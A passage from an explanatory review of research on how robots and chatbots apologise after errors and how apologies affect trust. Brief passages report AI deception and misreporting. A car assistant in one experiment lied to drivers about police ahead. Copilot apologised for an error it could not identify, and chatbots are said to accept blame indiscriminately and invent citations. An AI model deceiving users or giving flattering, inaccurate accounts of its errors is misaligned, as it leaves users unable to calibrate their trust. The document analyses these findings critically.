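| Repair | "I can exchange the ticket for one on the 18th." |
| Petition | "Please forgive me." |
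| Dialogue | It asks which train on the 18th would suit her, and uses her answer. |
| Engagement | Its wording and tone show concern for the trouble it has caused her. |
| Demonstration | It exchanges the ticket, and shows her the full date next time. |

Dialogue, engagement and demonstration are implicit components, which people usually convey through their manner and conduct. Harland and colleagues point out that a real apology uses only some of the components, and a mistake with a train ticket doesn't call for all of them. "Sorry, I booked the 11th instead of the 18th. Shall I change it?" has a cue, an affirmation and an offer of repair, and using "I" goes some way towards taking responsibility.

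The boundaries between some components of an apology are unclear. Harland and colleagues admit that they couldn't define regret precisely. Researchers have counted "I am really sorry", a plea for forgiveness and a robot covering its face with its hands as regret, so it isn't surprising that their results disagree. The study with the robot that covered its face came closest to testing whether a machine should look embarrassed. People didn't prefer the gesture to a spoken response, although two other studies found that facial expressions and gestures made a spoken apology more effective.

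### What each part is for

Harland and colleagues group the effects of an apology into three functions. The affective function is to meet the injured person's emotional needs, for example by reassuring her that someone understands the trouble she's had. The regulatory function is to show that the offender accepts the standard it broke. The informative function is to tell her what went wrong and what to expect in future.

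Trust here means the willingness to make yourself vulnerable to someone because you expect them to behave well. It rests on their ability to do the job, their integrity in keeping to acceptable principles, and their benevolence, or meaning well by you. The functions of an apology roughly match these three grounds. Information mainly supports trust in ability, the regulatory function supports trust in integrity, and emotional support strengthens trust in benevolence.

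Harland and colleagues' definitions suggest a function for each component, though they don't assign every one themselves. Affirmation and explanation give information, so they should bear mostly on ability. Responsibility and moral admission concern the standard, so they should bear on integrity. Regret, engagement and petition appeal to feeling, so they should bear on benevolence. Reform has two functions, since a promise to show the date commits the assistant to a standard and also tells the woman what will happen next time. Repair shows goodwill when the assistant offers it and ability when the new ticket is right.

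The mapping is useful because different errors damage different grounds for trust. Booking the wrong Friday mainly casts doubt on the assistant's ability, so an explanation and a new procedure should help more than "Please forgive me". If the assistant had chosen a more expensive train because its maker earned a commission, it would have damaged trust in its integrity and benevolence. A clear explanation would then justifiably reduce trust further.

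In two experiments that changed only a few words at a time, adding "sorry" to a plain report of an error raised trust. One of them, by Kraus and colleagues (2023), also compared three explanations for a robot's failure. "Something went wrong" did no better than no explanation, and "I was confused for a moment" did worse. Only "my sensor information was unclear" helped. This conflicts with a simple version of the media equation, since "I was confused for a moment" is an ordinary excuse between people. Perhaps people reject it from a machine because it claims a human state of mind. It also doesn't help them predict when the fault might come back, whereas someone who hears about the sensor can watch for poor light or a dirty lens.

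### Sorry, or a free drink

The first experiments came before the twelve-part scheme and mostly tested whether an apology from a machine did any good. Tzeng (2004), in *Toward a more civilized design*, had 269 high-school students play a guessing game on a computer, with deliberate flaws such as unhelpful help. Only some versions apologised for these flaws. The apologies made the program feel nicer, but the students played no better and their overall impressions of the program barely changed. The program's actual performance mattered more. McKenzie (2004), in *Civilised user interfaces*, passed the findings on to developers of the GNOME desktop software but warned that Taiwanese high-school students may not represent everyone. In a smaller follow-up, Akgun, Cagiltay and Tzeng (2005), in *Computer apology*, reported that apologetic messages in a game made players feel more respected and more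 comfortable.

*Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2010) compared a robot's apology with other ways of making amends, which neither game offered. The 317 participants saw an illustrated story in which Chris, who has a knee injury, asks a robot for a Coke and gets a Sprite. In one version the robot just says "OK" when Chris points out the mistake. In others it apologises, gives Chris the drink for free, or offers to try again.

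When the robot brought the wrong drink, ratings of Chris's satisfaction fell from 4.64 out of 5 to 2.16. An apology raised them to 2.46, which could be chance, and a free drink raised them to 2.68. The apology did much more for people's opinion of the robot. They liked it better and thought it more polite (3.97 against 3.24) and somewhat more competent. But their trust in it rose only from 2.84 to 3.01, which wasn't significant. A robot that brought the right drink scored 3.81, so the apology recovered less than a fifth of the lost trust.

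A warning in advance did at least as well. When the robot said beforehand that it might have trouble telling Coke from other sodas, trust after the mistake was 3.01, compared with 2.73 without the warning. The difference was statistically significant, partly because the groups were larger. The warning also cost nothing and gave Chris a chance to point at the right can.

The apologising robot also explained itself ("I thought this was Coke"), while the robot that said "OK" didn't. However, the free-drink and try-again robots gave the same explanation, and people didn't like them any better than the robot that said "OK". So the apology, rather than the explanation, probably made people like the robot more. A bigger weakness is that participants only imagined Chris's encounter with the robot. Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis found that people who merely read about a machine expected less rapport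 than people who actually dealt with one, so the study may understate the effect of an apology in person.

People who said they like a good relationship with a waiter responded best to the apology, while those who cared more about efficient service preferred the free drink. Lee and colleagues suggest that a robot could tell the two groups apart by whether someone says hello to it, and apologise to those who do. Clark and Fischer's "players" would then get the apology, and everyone else the free drink.

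Hamacher and colleagues (2016) tried something similar with a real humanoid robot that helped people make omelettes. Participants tended to prefer an expressive version that made mistakes to a more efficient one that didn't communicate. Some also seemed reluctant to hurt the robot's feelings, so their stated preference may partly reflect politeness toward a robot that looked sorry.

### When to apologise

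Some researchers have tested whether people will rely on a machine again by giving them a decision to make, because ratings don't show this. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, built a virtual office in which a robot guided people to a meeting room. The robot either went straight there or first led them through and around another room. Then a fire alarm went off, and participants had 30 seconds to leave, either by following the robot to an unmarked exit or by finding their own way out. After a direct trip, 71 per cent followed the robot, compared with 24 per cent after a detour.

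After leading people on a detour, the robot apologised or promised to do better in a speech bubble. Messages shown straight after the detour didn't significantly raise the share of people who followed it. When the messages appeared during the emergency, people followed the robot about as often as they followed one that had made no mistake. Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, report that 40 per cent followed after early messages and 79 per cent after late ones.

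Robinette and colleagues think the wording may explain why late messages worked better than early ones. A promise to be a better guide "next time" refers to an occasion that may never come, while "this time" commits the robot to something now. This explanation fits promises better than apologies, and the difference between early and late messages was itself significant only for promises. Pak and Rovira suggest another explanation, that the effect of any apology fades, so one made just before a decision has had less time to wear off.

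Nayyar and Wagner repeated the experiment and found an even larger gap, with 23 per cent following the robot after an early message and 70 per cent after a late one. When the late message disappeared after three seconds, 53 per cent followed. When they shortened the survey between the detour and the alarm, so that the early message was more recent, 33 per cent followed, but that increase could be chance. Without a fire alarm, timing made no clear difference.

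The effect is probably smaller than both studies suggest, because the researchers excluded everyone who couldn't say afterwards what the robot's message had been. In the repeat, that was 234 of 558 people. The early message appeared in a quiet meeting room, but the late one was displayed above the robot during an evacuation, so someone who ran straight for an exit sign might never have read it. Excluding those people removes some who ignored the robot, which raises the percentage who followed it. But if the exclusions alone produced the result, greetings and other neutral messages should also have seemed to win people back, and they didn't. This assumes the researchers applied the same exclusions to those groups.

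Harland and colleagues cite a customer service study in which people were less satisfied when a chatbot apologised late. The two findings are compatible, because one study measured how people felt about the service and the other measured whether they would follow a robot. The assistant that booked the wrong train should probably say sorry at once, to spare the woman's feelings. To keep her as a customer, it could also say when she next books that it got the date wrong last time and that this ticket is for Friday 8 January, which she can check.

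### Whose fault it was

The assistant can assign blame for the ticket in several ways. "I misread your message" is an internal attribution. "The booking site changed the date" and "You said 'next Friday'" are external attributions, though the second has the drawback of blaming the customer.

Between people, whether it is better to accept blame or shift it depends on the offence. Robinette and colleagues describe a study of job candidates who had done something wrong in a previous job. Admitting a personal failing ("I was unaware of that law") helped somewhat when the problem was competence. Blaming someone else ("My boss pressured me to do it") worked when the problem was integrity, since it suggests that the candidate is honest when not under pressure.

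Kim and Song (2021) found that which apology works better depends on what the machine looks like. According to Harland and colleagues, humanlike agents regained more trust by blaming themselves, and machinelike agents by blaming something else. If people treated every computer as a social actor to the same degree, appearance shouldn't change which apology works better. The result fits Lombard and Xu's graded version of the theory better. It may also be that people find it natural for a humanlike agent to make a mistake, but look for a cause such as bad data when a plain machine fails.

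Other studies mostly favour taking the blame. People preferred smart speakers and pharmacy robots that did so, though another study found no difference. People disliked machines that blamed the user, and doing so didn't repair trust, but it did make people less inclined to comply with a machine when they shouldn't. Harland and colleagues mention that the results may disagree because people respond to whether the blame is correct. No study in their review had tested this directly. A simple test would compare two versions of the train error, one of them really the booking site's fault.

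Denial is the riskiest response. In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), a robot broke a promise to its human opponent in a competitive game, then either apologised or denied doing anything wrong. It framed the breach as a matter of either competence or integrity. Among the 82 participants, those who received the integrity framing and a denial were significantly more likely to retaliate against the robot. Fogg and Nass had seen something like retaliation from people whose computer had merely done a poor web search.

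### When it happens again

Most apology experiments stop after one error. In *Having the Right Attitude* (2022) and later experiments with the same design, Esterwood and Robert had a robot get three of ten tasks wrong, with correct ones in between. When the robot didn't respond to its errors, each one lowered trust further. Apologies, explanations and promises reduced the loss, by an amount that depended on how many errors had already happened, but none of them brought trust back to where it started. People who liked the idea of working with robots responded better to apologies, while denial seemed to work best on people who strongly disliked the idea.

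Promises repair trust best before people have had time to check them. In one experiment, a robot that promised to improve regained more trust than one that explained its failure. Albayram and colleagues (2020) followed people for longer, over a series of trials. When their system promised to do better next time, trust rose at first, but it dropped sharply and people became frustrated when performance stayed the same. Another version, which told people "I cannot do better than this", gained less trust at the start, but people found it more believable and were much less frustrated. Nesset and colleagues found that a robot that made a promise and failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing.

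The woman with the train ticket is in the same position as Albayram's participants. If the assistant promises to show her the full date and then books another wrong day without showing it, she has both the repeated mistake and the broken promise as reasons to stop using it. Some assistants start every conversation afresh, and these shouldn't promise anything about next time unless their makers have built the new step into the software.

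In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people each solved six puzzles with a real one-armed robot that failed in the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or didn't close its gripper far enough to pick a piece up and carried on as if holding it. After one failure it showed no sign of noticing. After another it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to fix it if necessary. After the remaining one it named the fault, apologised and fixed the mistake itself if there was anything to fix.

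Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 to 5.69 after the first failure, but later failures didn't reliably lower it further. Trust was clearly higher when the robot acknowledged a misplaced piece or a missed grip than when it carried on without comment. A vague admission raised trust nearly as much as an exact one with a repair. One participant said of the silent robot, "I was very lost and unsure whether to help or not." This supports the informative function, because people needed to know whose job it was to fix the puzzle.

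Acknowledging the freeze made no reliable difference to trust. Many participants took the pause for thinking time, and Tabatabaei and colleagues suspect that calling it a failure may even have lowered trust, though their tests didn't show this. An assistant that apologises for every short delay may be pointing out faults that users hadn't noticed.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the apology from that of the information given with it, because every acknowledgement included "I apologise". The researchers also warned participants beforehand that the robot might make minor errors and could detect some of them. Lee and colleagues had found that such a warning softens the effect of an error, which may help explain why trust held up better than in Esterwood and Robert's experiments.

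Actions may repair trust better than words. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Lane and colleagues in which robots that corrected their mistakes without asking restored more trust than robots that waited for permission. Acting without permission suits a puzzle better than a train ticket, because the assistant's original mistake was to spend the woman's money without checking, and buying a second ticket without checking would repeat it.

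Harland and colleagues found no study with human participants that directly tested demonstration, meaning an apology followed by a real improvement. An apology ought to help most in that case, but experiments with scripted errors are badly suited to testing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WSM-Aware HRI*, try to avoid the need for an apology. Their robot system uses a language model to identify the unstated assumptions in an instruction, then checks them before acting. They have tested it on ten everyday cases but haven't measured trust. An assistant built this way would notice that "next Friday" could mean two different dates and ask the woman which one she meant.

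### Errors too serious for a sorry

Nearly all of these machines made mistakes that did little harm, such as bringing the wrong soda, taking a roundabout route in a virtual office, or putting a puzzle piece in the wrong place. Harland and colleagues report that more severe errors need a bigger effort to put right, and that explanations restore less trust as severity rises. In two similar studies, people responded well to a cute or joking apology when the failure had trivial consequences, such as a missed morning workout, but preferred a plain apology when it made the customer late for work. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, plan to test the same pattern with 160 people and a simulated warehouse robot. They have no results yet, and every participant will get an apology, so the study won't show whether either kind is better than none.

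For grave harm, there is little evidence beyond what people say they would want. When Galdon and colleagues surveyed people about unintended errors with severe consequences, about as many preferred compensation as an apology. That doesn't show how someone who has lost a job or been injured would react to a machine's apology. Clark and Fischer's distinction between the machine and the party responsible for it suggests that such a person would want to hear from the company.

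Trust is also hard to repair after dishonesty. Robinette and colleagues cite an experiment with human partners in which a promise to do better repaired trust after an honest mistake but not after a deception. In an experiment by Rogers and colleagues (2023), a car's voice assistant lied to people driving in an emergency, claiming to have detected police ahead so that they would slow down. Of the responses tested, saying nothing about the deception preserved trust best, and an apology that admitted it preserved trust worst.

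Drivers who learn that their assistant will lie to them for their own good ought to trust its next warning less, because they have learned something true and important about it. The apology "failed" only because the experiment scored it by how much trust it restored, so the result is not a good reason for a company to keep quiet.

### Liking a machine and relying on it

The same problem appears in the rest of this research. Tzeng's apologies made a program feel nicer without changing what people thought of its performance. Lee and colleagues' apology raised liking significantly but trust hardly at all. Harland and colleagues mention an early study in which a robot's apology restored its likeability but only part of its perceived intelligence. An apology can therefore succeed with users, and persuade them to use the machine again, even when doing so would be unwise.

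How far the woman should rely on her assistant depends on how often it errs and what an error costs. Suppose it gets one booking in twenty wrong, and each wrong ticket costs £40 to put right. Leaving a booking unchecked then costs her £2 on average, so it is worth spending ten seconds to check the date. If the assistant apologises so charmingly that she stops checking, she loses an average of £2 a booking. If its new procedure cuts the error rate to one in a thousand, the average loss falls to 4p and she can reasonably stop. Her trust might be equally high in both cases, so judging whether it is justified requires knowing the error rate.

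Trust can also be too low. A user who abandons the improved assistant because of one bad ticket loses a useful service, and a good explanation might bring her back. Researchers use the term "trust calibration" for matching trust to actual performance.

Robinette and colleagues' evacuation study shows how easily a message can restore more trust than the evidence justifies. In one version, the robot's speech bubble read "This exit is closer," with no apology or promise. People who had just followed the robot on a pointless detour went with it far more often than when it gave no message. The exit was about as far away as the one with a sign, but nobody checked. They got out only because the robot was leading them to a real exit. Nayyar and Wagner cite an earlier experiment in which people kept following a robot in an emergency despite its poor performance, without any persuasion.

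Karli and colleagues found that people trusted an apologising robot more when it acted as their supervisor than when it acted as their student, and that some complied with it when they shouldn't have. A company that judges its apologies by whether customers return will tend to choose the wording that restores the most trust, however often the machine makes mistakes.

Harland and colleagues found one study that instead measured whether people's trust matched the system's ability. Jensen and Khan (2022) had a system follow its errors with a warning that poor image quality might make it less accurate in the next round. People who got the warning thought the system had more integrity, and their trust was slightly better matched to its performance, though that result was only marginally significant. Most of them still expected the system to improve, more than in any other group.

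## Which responses to an error chatbot users prefer

*Who's Sorry Now*, by Zahra Ashktorab and colleagues at IBM Research and the University at Albany, tested which response people prefer after a chatbot makes an error: an explanation of what went wrong, a message about the trouble it caused, or a two-word apology followed by the right answer.

### Rote, explanatory or empathic

The 162 participants read short chats between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, the chatbot got the time of her reservation wrong. In another, it recommended an academic paper that didn't exist. In the third, Alice said she liked problem solving and teamwork, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching, and she asked whether it would have suggested the same to a boy.

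Participants then saw two replies to Alice's complaint and picked one. Every reply contained an apology followed by the same successful fix. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an explanatory one also described how the error happened, and an empathic one mentioned the error's effect on Alice. Each participant made nine choices, with three pairings for each of three errors.

For the reservation, the rote reply was "I'm sorry. Your booking is for 6:00 PM New York Time." The explanatory reply added, "It looks like I didn't account for the time zone difference". The empathic reply began "I'm so sorry" and continued, "I realize this mix-up might have caused some confusion and inconvenience." Alice said the reply sounded right and thanked the chatbot, whichever one a participant picked.

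The table shows which apology users preferred in each pairing. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if users had no real preference. Because Ashktorab and colleagues made three comparisons for each error, they counted a result as significant only if p was below 0.017, not the usual 0.05.

| Pairing | Wrong booking time | Biased career advice | Invented citation |
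|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory or rote | Explanatory (p < 0.001) | No clear winner (p = 0.333) | No clear winner (p = 0.040) |
| Empathic or rote | Empathic (p = 0.005) | Empathic (p < 0.001) | No clear winner (p = 0.434) |
| Explanatory or empathic | Explanatory (p < 0.001) | Empathic (p = 0.001) | No clear winner (p = 0.205) |

When the researchers pooled all 1,326 choices, people preferred explanatory apologies most and rote ones least, and the differences were significant. Judging from the percentages the paper gives for the reasons behind these choices, the explanatory apology won about 60 per cent of its pairings, the empathic one 49 per cent and the rote one 41 per cent. People who chose the rote apology, a bare "I'm sorry", over a longer one said in 61 per cent of cases that they liked it because it was short and direct.

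About half of the people who chose an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation. One didn't want to be "left in the dark". People who chose an empathic apology most often mentioned that it recognised the effect of the error (26 per cent) or sounded warm and sincere (25 per cent). The most common complaint about both apologies was that they contained unnecessary information. A few people found the empathic apology patronising, grovelling or fake.

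In 12 per cent of cases where people rejected an explanatory apology, they said that it made excuses or shifted the blame. This was a particular problem with the career advice, where the chatbot explained that its suggestion reflected stereotypes "present in my training set" and some participants took this as a justification. The explanation was accurate, but people also respond badly when someone blames a sexist remark on their upbringing, even if that is true.

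The empathic reply to the biased advice admitted that such a recommendation "can limit people's choice in unfair ways". This reply both showed concern and explained what was wrong with the advice, so it is unclear which made people prefer it. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend that an explanation in such cases also acknowledge the harm and take responsibility, but they didn't test a reply that did all of this. Not everyone thought that Alice had been wronged. People called the error minor in 40 per cent of the comments and major in 19 per cent, and one participant thought Alice "overly sensitive".

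People said they would trust the chatbot less next time after the invented citation than after the wrong booking time, but they did not clearly prefer one apology over another. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people have no familiar pattern to go by, because a person who makes up a source seldom confesses the moment someone checks it. The chatbot's explanation may also have undermined its correction. It said that it generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them, then offered another citation. A careful reader would doubt that one too, though Alice accepted it at once.

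People who enjoy small talk with chatbots chose the empathic reply more often. The published coefficient implies that someone who scored 6 out of 7 for enjoying small talk would choose it about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for someone who scored 2. The apology from the robot that brought the wrong drink also worked best on sociable people. People who strongly wanted to understand and predict a chatbot's behaviour preferred explanations.

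People who credited chatbots with less ability to think, plan or understand feelings were also more likely to choose the empathic reply, which suggests that liking a sympathetic reply doesn't depend on believing that the chatbot has feelings. This link is not very secure (p = 0.024), since the researchers tested eight characteristics against each of three apologies and could expect about one such result by chance. But other results support the same conclusion, since two thirds of participants wrote that chatbots lack human qualities such as emotions, and people still chose the empathic reply in nearly half of its pairings.

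The study measured which of two replies people preferred. It didn't measure whether either would restore their trust. Participants read about Alice's problem rather than having one themselves, and they saw the replies side by side, whereas a real user sees only one. A reply that seems thoughtful next to a shorter one might be tiresome by the third error. And since every reply led to a successful fix, the study can't show how users would react to an apology if the second answer was also wrong.

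Every reply also contained the word "sorry", so the closest option for people who would have preferred only the correct time was the shortest apology. The number who praised its brevity suggests that some people had that preference. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend including a version without an apology in future experiments.

### An apology or just the answer

Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can "AI" Repair Trust?*, compared an apology with no attempt at repair. Their 357 participants dealt with an online shop's customer-service chatbot, which either misinterpreted a request or failed to understand it. The chatbot then tried one of four remedies. Two were human-like, an apology and a question to the customer. The other two were showing what had led to the answer and offering alternatives to choose from, both taken from research on making AI systems explain their outputs.

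The apology, the explanation and the alternatives each raised trust compared with the group that got no repair, but asking the customer a question didn't. The human-like remedies as a whole did no better than the others. Remedies that the chatbot carried out by itself worked better than those that needed the customer's help.

TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* describes a further study by the same researchers, with 261 people. Again the human-like and system-like remedies restored people's stated trust about equally, but people who got the system-like explanations were significantly more likely to go on using the chatbot. In the university's illustration, such an explanation is a list of words with weights, including "Jeans: +0.78" and "Missing: +0.65". A customer who learns which words counted most can phrase the next request better.

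These results partly support CASA, since an apology did more than no repair. But a list of numbers with no polite wording did as well as the apology on people's ratings and better on measures of their behavior. People may respond to a chatbot's apology as a social gesture and still choose the chatbot that shows them how it works.

A company that has fixed the fault wants to know whether "Sorry, your parcel arrives on Tuesday" works better than "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday." Comparing an apology with an unrepaired error also doesn't quite test this. If customers in the no-repair group also didn't get the right answer, the apology may have seemed better partly because of any help that came with it. To isolate the effect of "sorry", a researcher would have to give both groups the same fix.

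OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence* summarises an academic paper on whether people still followed advice after an apology. Participants estimated weights or scored attractiveness with the help of an AI system or a human expert. The adviser was accurate at first, then made an obvious error, and then either apologised or said nothing about it. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved their estimates toward the adviser's. For example, someone who first guesses 70 kilograms, hears 80 and settles on 75 has moved half the distance and scores 0.5.

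A simple apology from the AI didn't significantly restore reliance or confidence. After an error and an apology, reliance fell by 0.45 when the adviser was an AI and by 0.34 when it was a human. An AI apology that blamed outside causes restored some reliance on the weight estimates. OwnYourAI sells AI consulting, and its summary gives no sample sizes, so its results are weaker evidence than the Dortmund experiments. But the two sets of results are compatible, because Konopka and Wiesche measured how much people said they trusted the chatbot after an apology, and people can feel reassured without following its advice.

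### When the chatbot corrects itself

Alice spotted every error herself, but many users don't, which raises the question of who should tell them. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) compared a chatbot that corrected its own mistake with one that left the correction to another source.

In one study, 120 people talked for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked how their day was going and mentioned that Italian was its favourite cuisine. Drew then told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, a third of the participants got a correction from Drew, a third from a web page and a third from Dr Kerry, an expert chatbot. When a chatbot gave the correction, it asked people for their reasons, challenged them with evidence and invited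 them to think again.

All three corrections worked equally well against the false belief, reducing it by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, but people thought better of Drew when it corrected itself. They rated its trustworthiness 5.59 out of 7 in that case, 4.79 when Dr Kerry made the correction and 4.76 when the web page did. Ratings of its expertise followed the same pattern, at 5.52, 4.72 and 4.78. These differences are medium-sized, at about 0.6 standard deviations.

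People who heard the correction from Drew often said it showed honesty. One wrote that a small amount of misinformation "makes the bot feel more real". In the other groups, Drew's earlier friendliness could count against it. One person who heard the correction from Dr Kerry decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie to me!"

Drew had a better reputation when it corrected itself than when somebody else corrected it. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repaired the error without damaging Drew's credibility, but its reputation may still have suffered. The experiment had no group in which the error went uncorrected, and participants rated Drew only at the end, so there is no earlier score to compare with 5.59. Judging by the published test statistics, the analysis also covered about 102 people, not 120.

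People rated Dr Kerry's expertise at 5.59, almost the same as Drew's when Drew supplied the correction. They seem to have credited whoever presented the evidence with knowing it. If so, Drew may have gained less from admitting a mistake than from having a second conversation in which it was right.

Sen and Lee also found that people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their minds further, but only when the correction came from Drew. They report that a person's bond with Drew accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in how far beliefs moved, which is almost certainly too high. The published figures are consistent with a statistical model that has no baseline term. In such a model, predicting the same average change for everyone would already score about 75 per cent. The simple correlation between self-disclosure and belief change was 0.38, which accounts for about 15 per cent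 of the variation. Even that estimate is uncertain because the groups had about 33 people each.

Self-correction can also mislead users. One participant wrote that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", but Drew had learned nothing, since the researchers had planned both the error and the correction. Sen and Lee cite an earlier study by Bluvstein and colleagues in which people found agents that corrected their own errors more capable than agents that made none. A company that relied on such ratings would have little reason to remove small errors, as long as the chatbot admitted them.

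Sen and Lee varied who made the correction, not whether it came with an apology. Their advice that chatbots should correct themselves therefore fits both a plain "I was wrong about spinach" and a much longer apology.

### Sympathy

The empathic replies in *Who's Sorry Now* mostly mentioned consequences, such as inconvenience and wasted time. It seems to be riskier for a chatbot to claim that it recognises or shares the user's feelings. Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang tested such claims in three experiments, reported in "Bots with Empathy" (*MIS Quarterly*). One of the experiments used a live chatbot built on a language model, according to the University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026).

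The university article *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026) reports that customers often became more annoyed when a chatbot acknowledged and mirrored their negative emotions after a service failure. The researchers call this reactance, the irritation people feel when something threatens their sense of control or oversteps a boundary. Customers disliked the idea that a machine could detect and respond to their feelings. They also thought the chatbot was less competent and were less satisfied with the service. Sympathy from a human employee still helped.

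This is a clear exception to the media equation, because the same social act had opposite effects depending on who performed it. By contrast, Dlodlo (2025), in *Anthropomorphic service recovery*, describes human-like recovery as "the panacea" when automated customer service fails. That is hard to reconcile with customers reacting badly to one of the most human-like things a chatbot can say.

Han, Yin and Zhang, who also wrote "Bots with Empathy", had proposed a possible explanation in an earlier paper, *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service* (2022). They distinguished sympathy about a bad experience with a product from sympathy about the chatbot's own failure. They expected sympathy about the product to make the chatbot seem warmer and so improve ratings of the service. They expected sympathy about its own failure to make it seem less competent, perhaps by drawing attention to the failure.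 Their laboratory results were only suggestive, but they imply that a chatbot could safely express sympathy about a broken kettle and should be careful about doing so for its own wrong answer.

Ashktorab and colleagues' participants still chose an empathic apology for the chatbot's own biased advice. The wording may explain the difference, since "I realize this mix-up might have caused some confusion" makes no claim about what the user is feeling. The participants were also judging an apology to Alice and had no frustration of their own, and people seem to find a machine's sympathy more acceptable when it is for someone else. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving users with a real problem a reply that either mentions the inconvenience or says that the chatbot shares their frustration.

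Sympathy and information may also work best together. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (Hill, Owen and Hough, 2026) describes a robot experiment by Kim Jihwan and colleagues in which emotional, apologetic feedback improved trust and reduced frustration, while explanations and guidance improved understanding. Guidance alone could seem cold or dismissive, and the combination did best.

### Jokes, embarrassment and distress

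There is much less evidence about other human reactions to a mistake. *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust* describes a planned warehouse-robot experiment on joking apologies, in which participants will also be asked how funny they found the apology. Otherwise, a bad joke could make it look as though humour in general doesn't work.

Hill and colleagues instructed a version of Claude to match its manner to the task, recovering from an error politely when correcting grammar and warmly when giving emotional support. Its replies scored 77 per cent, against 49 per cent without the instructions. But the judges were eight other AI agents and no people took part, so the scores don't show what users like. The complaint was always "I don't think that is right. Please try again", whether or not the chatbot had made a mistake, so a chatbot that apologised warmly for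 a correct answer could have scored well. Ashktorab and colleagues object that current chatbots tend to accept blame for anything a user dislikes.

People also blush, fret and get flustered when they make a mistake. Some language models produce similarly flustered text, though no one designed it as a response to users. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), a study of emotional instability in language models, rates the frustration in a model's replies on a ten-point scale. A reply scores 1 if it flows smoothly and 10 if it expresses overwhelming exasperation or a complete inability to cope. "I don't know what else to try" counts as a sign of frustration. The scale doesn't measure how the replies affect readers, and the researchers treat the instability as a fault to reduce.

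The closest evidence concerns a different kind of lapse. Hill and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cox and colleagues that compared several chatbot tones, including "verbal leakage", in which the chatbot seemed to reveal sensitive information by accident. This tone made users feel guiltier than the others did and kept them most engaged. A polite tone caused the least anger and surprise. If a flustered apology also makes users feel guilty and keeps them engaged, they might feel obliged to comfort the chatbot, much as some cooks in the recipe study reassured their assistant. A company that measured only how long people kept chatting would count that as a success.

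## Whether a chatbot can apologise and whether it should

In October 2024 a user told Microsoft's chatbot Copilot that a wrong answer it had given "the other day" had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that it understood how frustrating this was, and that the user's trust was important to it. It also asked what the topic had been, so it was apologising for an error it couldn't identify and might never have made. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), who report the exchange in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that chatbots can't really apologise, even when their words fit the occasion.

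They take the question seriously partly because of CASA. If people respond socially to a chatbot's "sorry", an empty apology could mislead them.

### Twelve features of a full apology

In 2008 the philosopher Nick Smith listed twelve features of a "categorical apology", the most serious and formal kind. The table applies them to the assistant that booked a train for Friday 11 December when the woman meant the 18th, assuming the assistant has a memory and can use the booking site.

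| Feature of a categorical apology | The assistant that booked the wrong train |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges the facts | Yes. It can look up the booking and name the wrong date. |
| Accepts responsibility | It can write that the mistake was its own. |
| Comes from someone with the standing to accept blame | Doubtful. It made the booking, but a company runs it. |
| Faces the real harm, not a smaller one | Yes, if it mentions the wasted money and not just "confusion". |
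| Identifies the moral principle | It can name one, such as asking before spending someone's money. |
| Shares that principle with the victim | Unclear. |
| Recognises the victim as a moral agent | In words. |
| Conveys unconditional regret | In words. |
| Reaches the victim | Yes. |
| Commits to reform and redress | Partly. It can exchange the ticket and save a note to show her the full date in future. |
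| Has the right intentions | Unclear. |
| Has the right emotions, such as guilt | Nobody has shown this. |

A bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold acknowledges the delay and reaches the caller, but has few of the other features of an apology. Magnus and colleagues think Copilot's longer reply did no better, because writing about sympathy isn't the same as having it. An assistant with memory and tools improves on Copilot only in ways the woman can check, such as the facts and the new ticket, and it is as hard as before to establish whether it feels regret.

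Harland and colleagues' components of an apology describe its content, so a machine could in principle supply them all. Smith's list also sets requirements for the apologiser, which machines don't fully meet. But Smith treats the list as a benchmark, and many ordinary human apologies don't meet it either. Someone who says sorry for treading on your foot rarely identifies a moral principle. The list therefore shows only that chatbots don't make the weightiest apologies. Magnus and colleagues need further arguments to show that chatbots don't apologise at all.

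### Saying sorry as an act

Their next argument uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a performative utterance, which performs an act when the right person says it in the right circumstances. A judge who reads out a guilty verdict convicts the defendant. Saying "I apologise" also performs an act, whereas "I am angry" only reports a feeling. Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots have anything like the beliefs needed to make an assertion, and Magnus and colleagues doubt that they do. But they say beliefs wouldn't be enough, because an apology also requires agency and social standing.

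Machines already perform some acts of this kind. Electronic systems call balls out at tennis tournaments, and their calls count under the rules. When the assistant bought the ticket with the woman's money, the purchase counted because she had authorised it, whether or not the assistant had formed any intention. A company could also authorise its assistant to apologise in the company's name, as a bakery authorises the person behind the counter. That apology could be genuine, but it would come from the company rather than the assistant.

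Magnus and colleagues argue that an assistant would need first-person attitudes to apologise on its own account. When you hear someone say "I am angry", you conclude that the speaker is angry, not that you are. Similarly, a chatbot writes "I" because the text it learned from is full of first-person sentences, and repeating them doesn't give it beliefs about itself.

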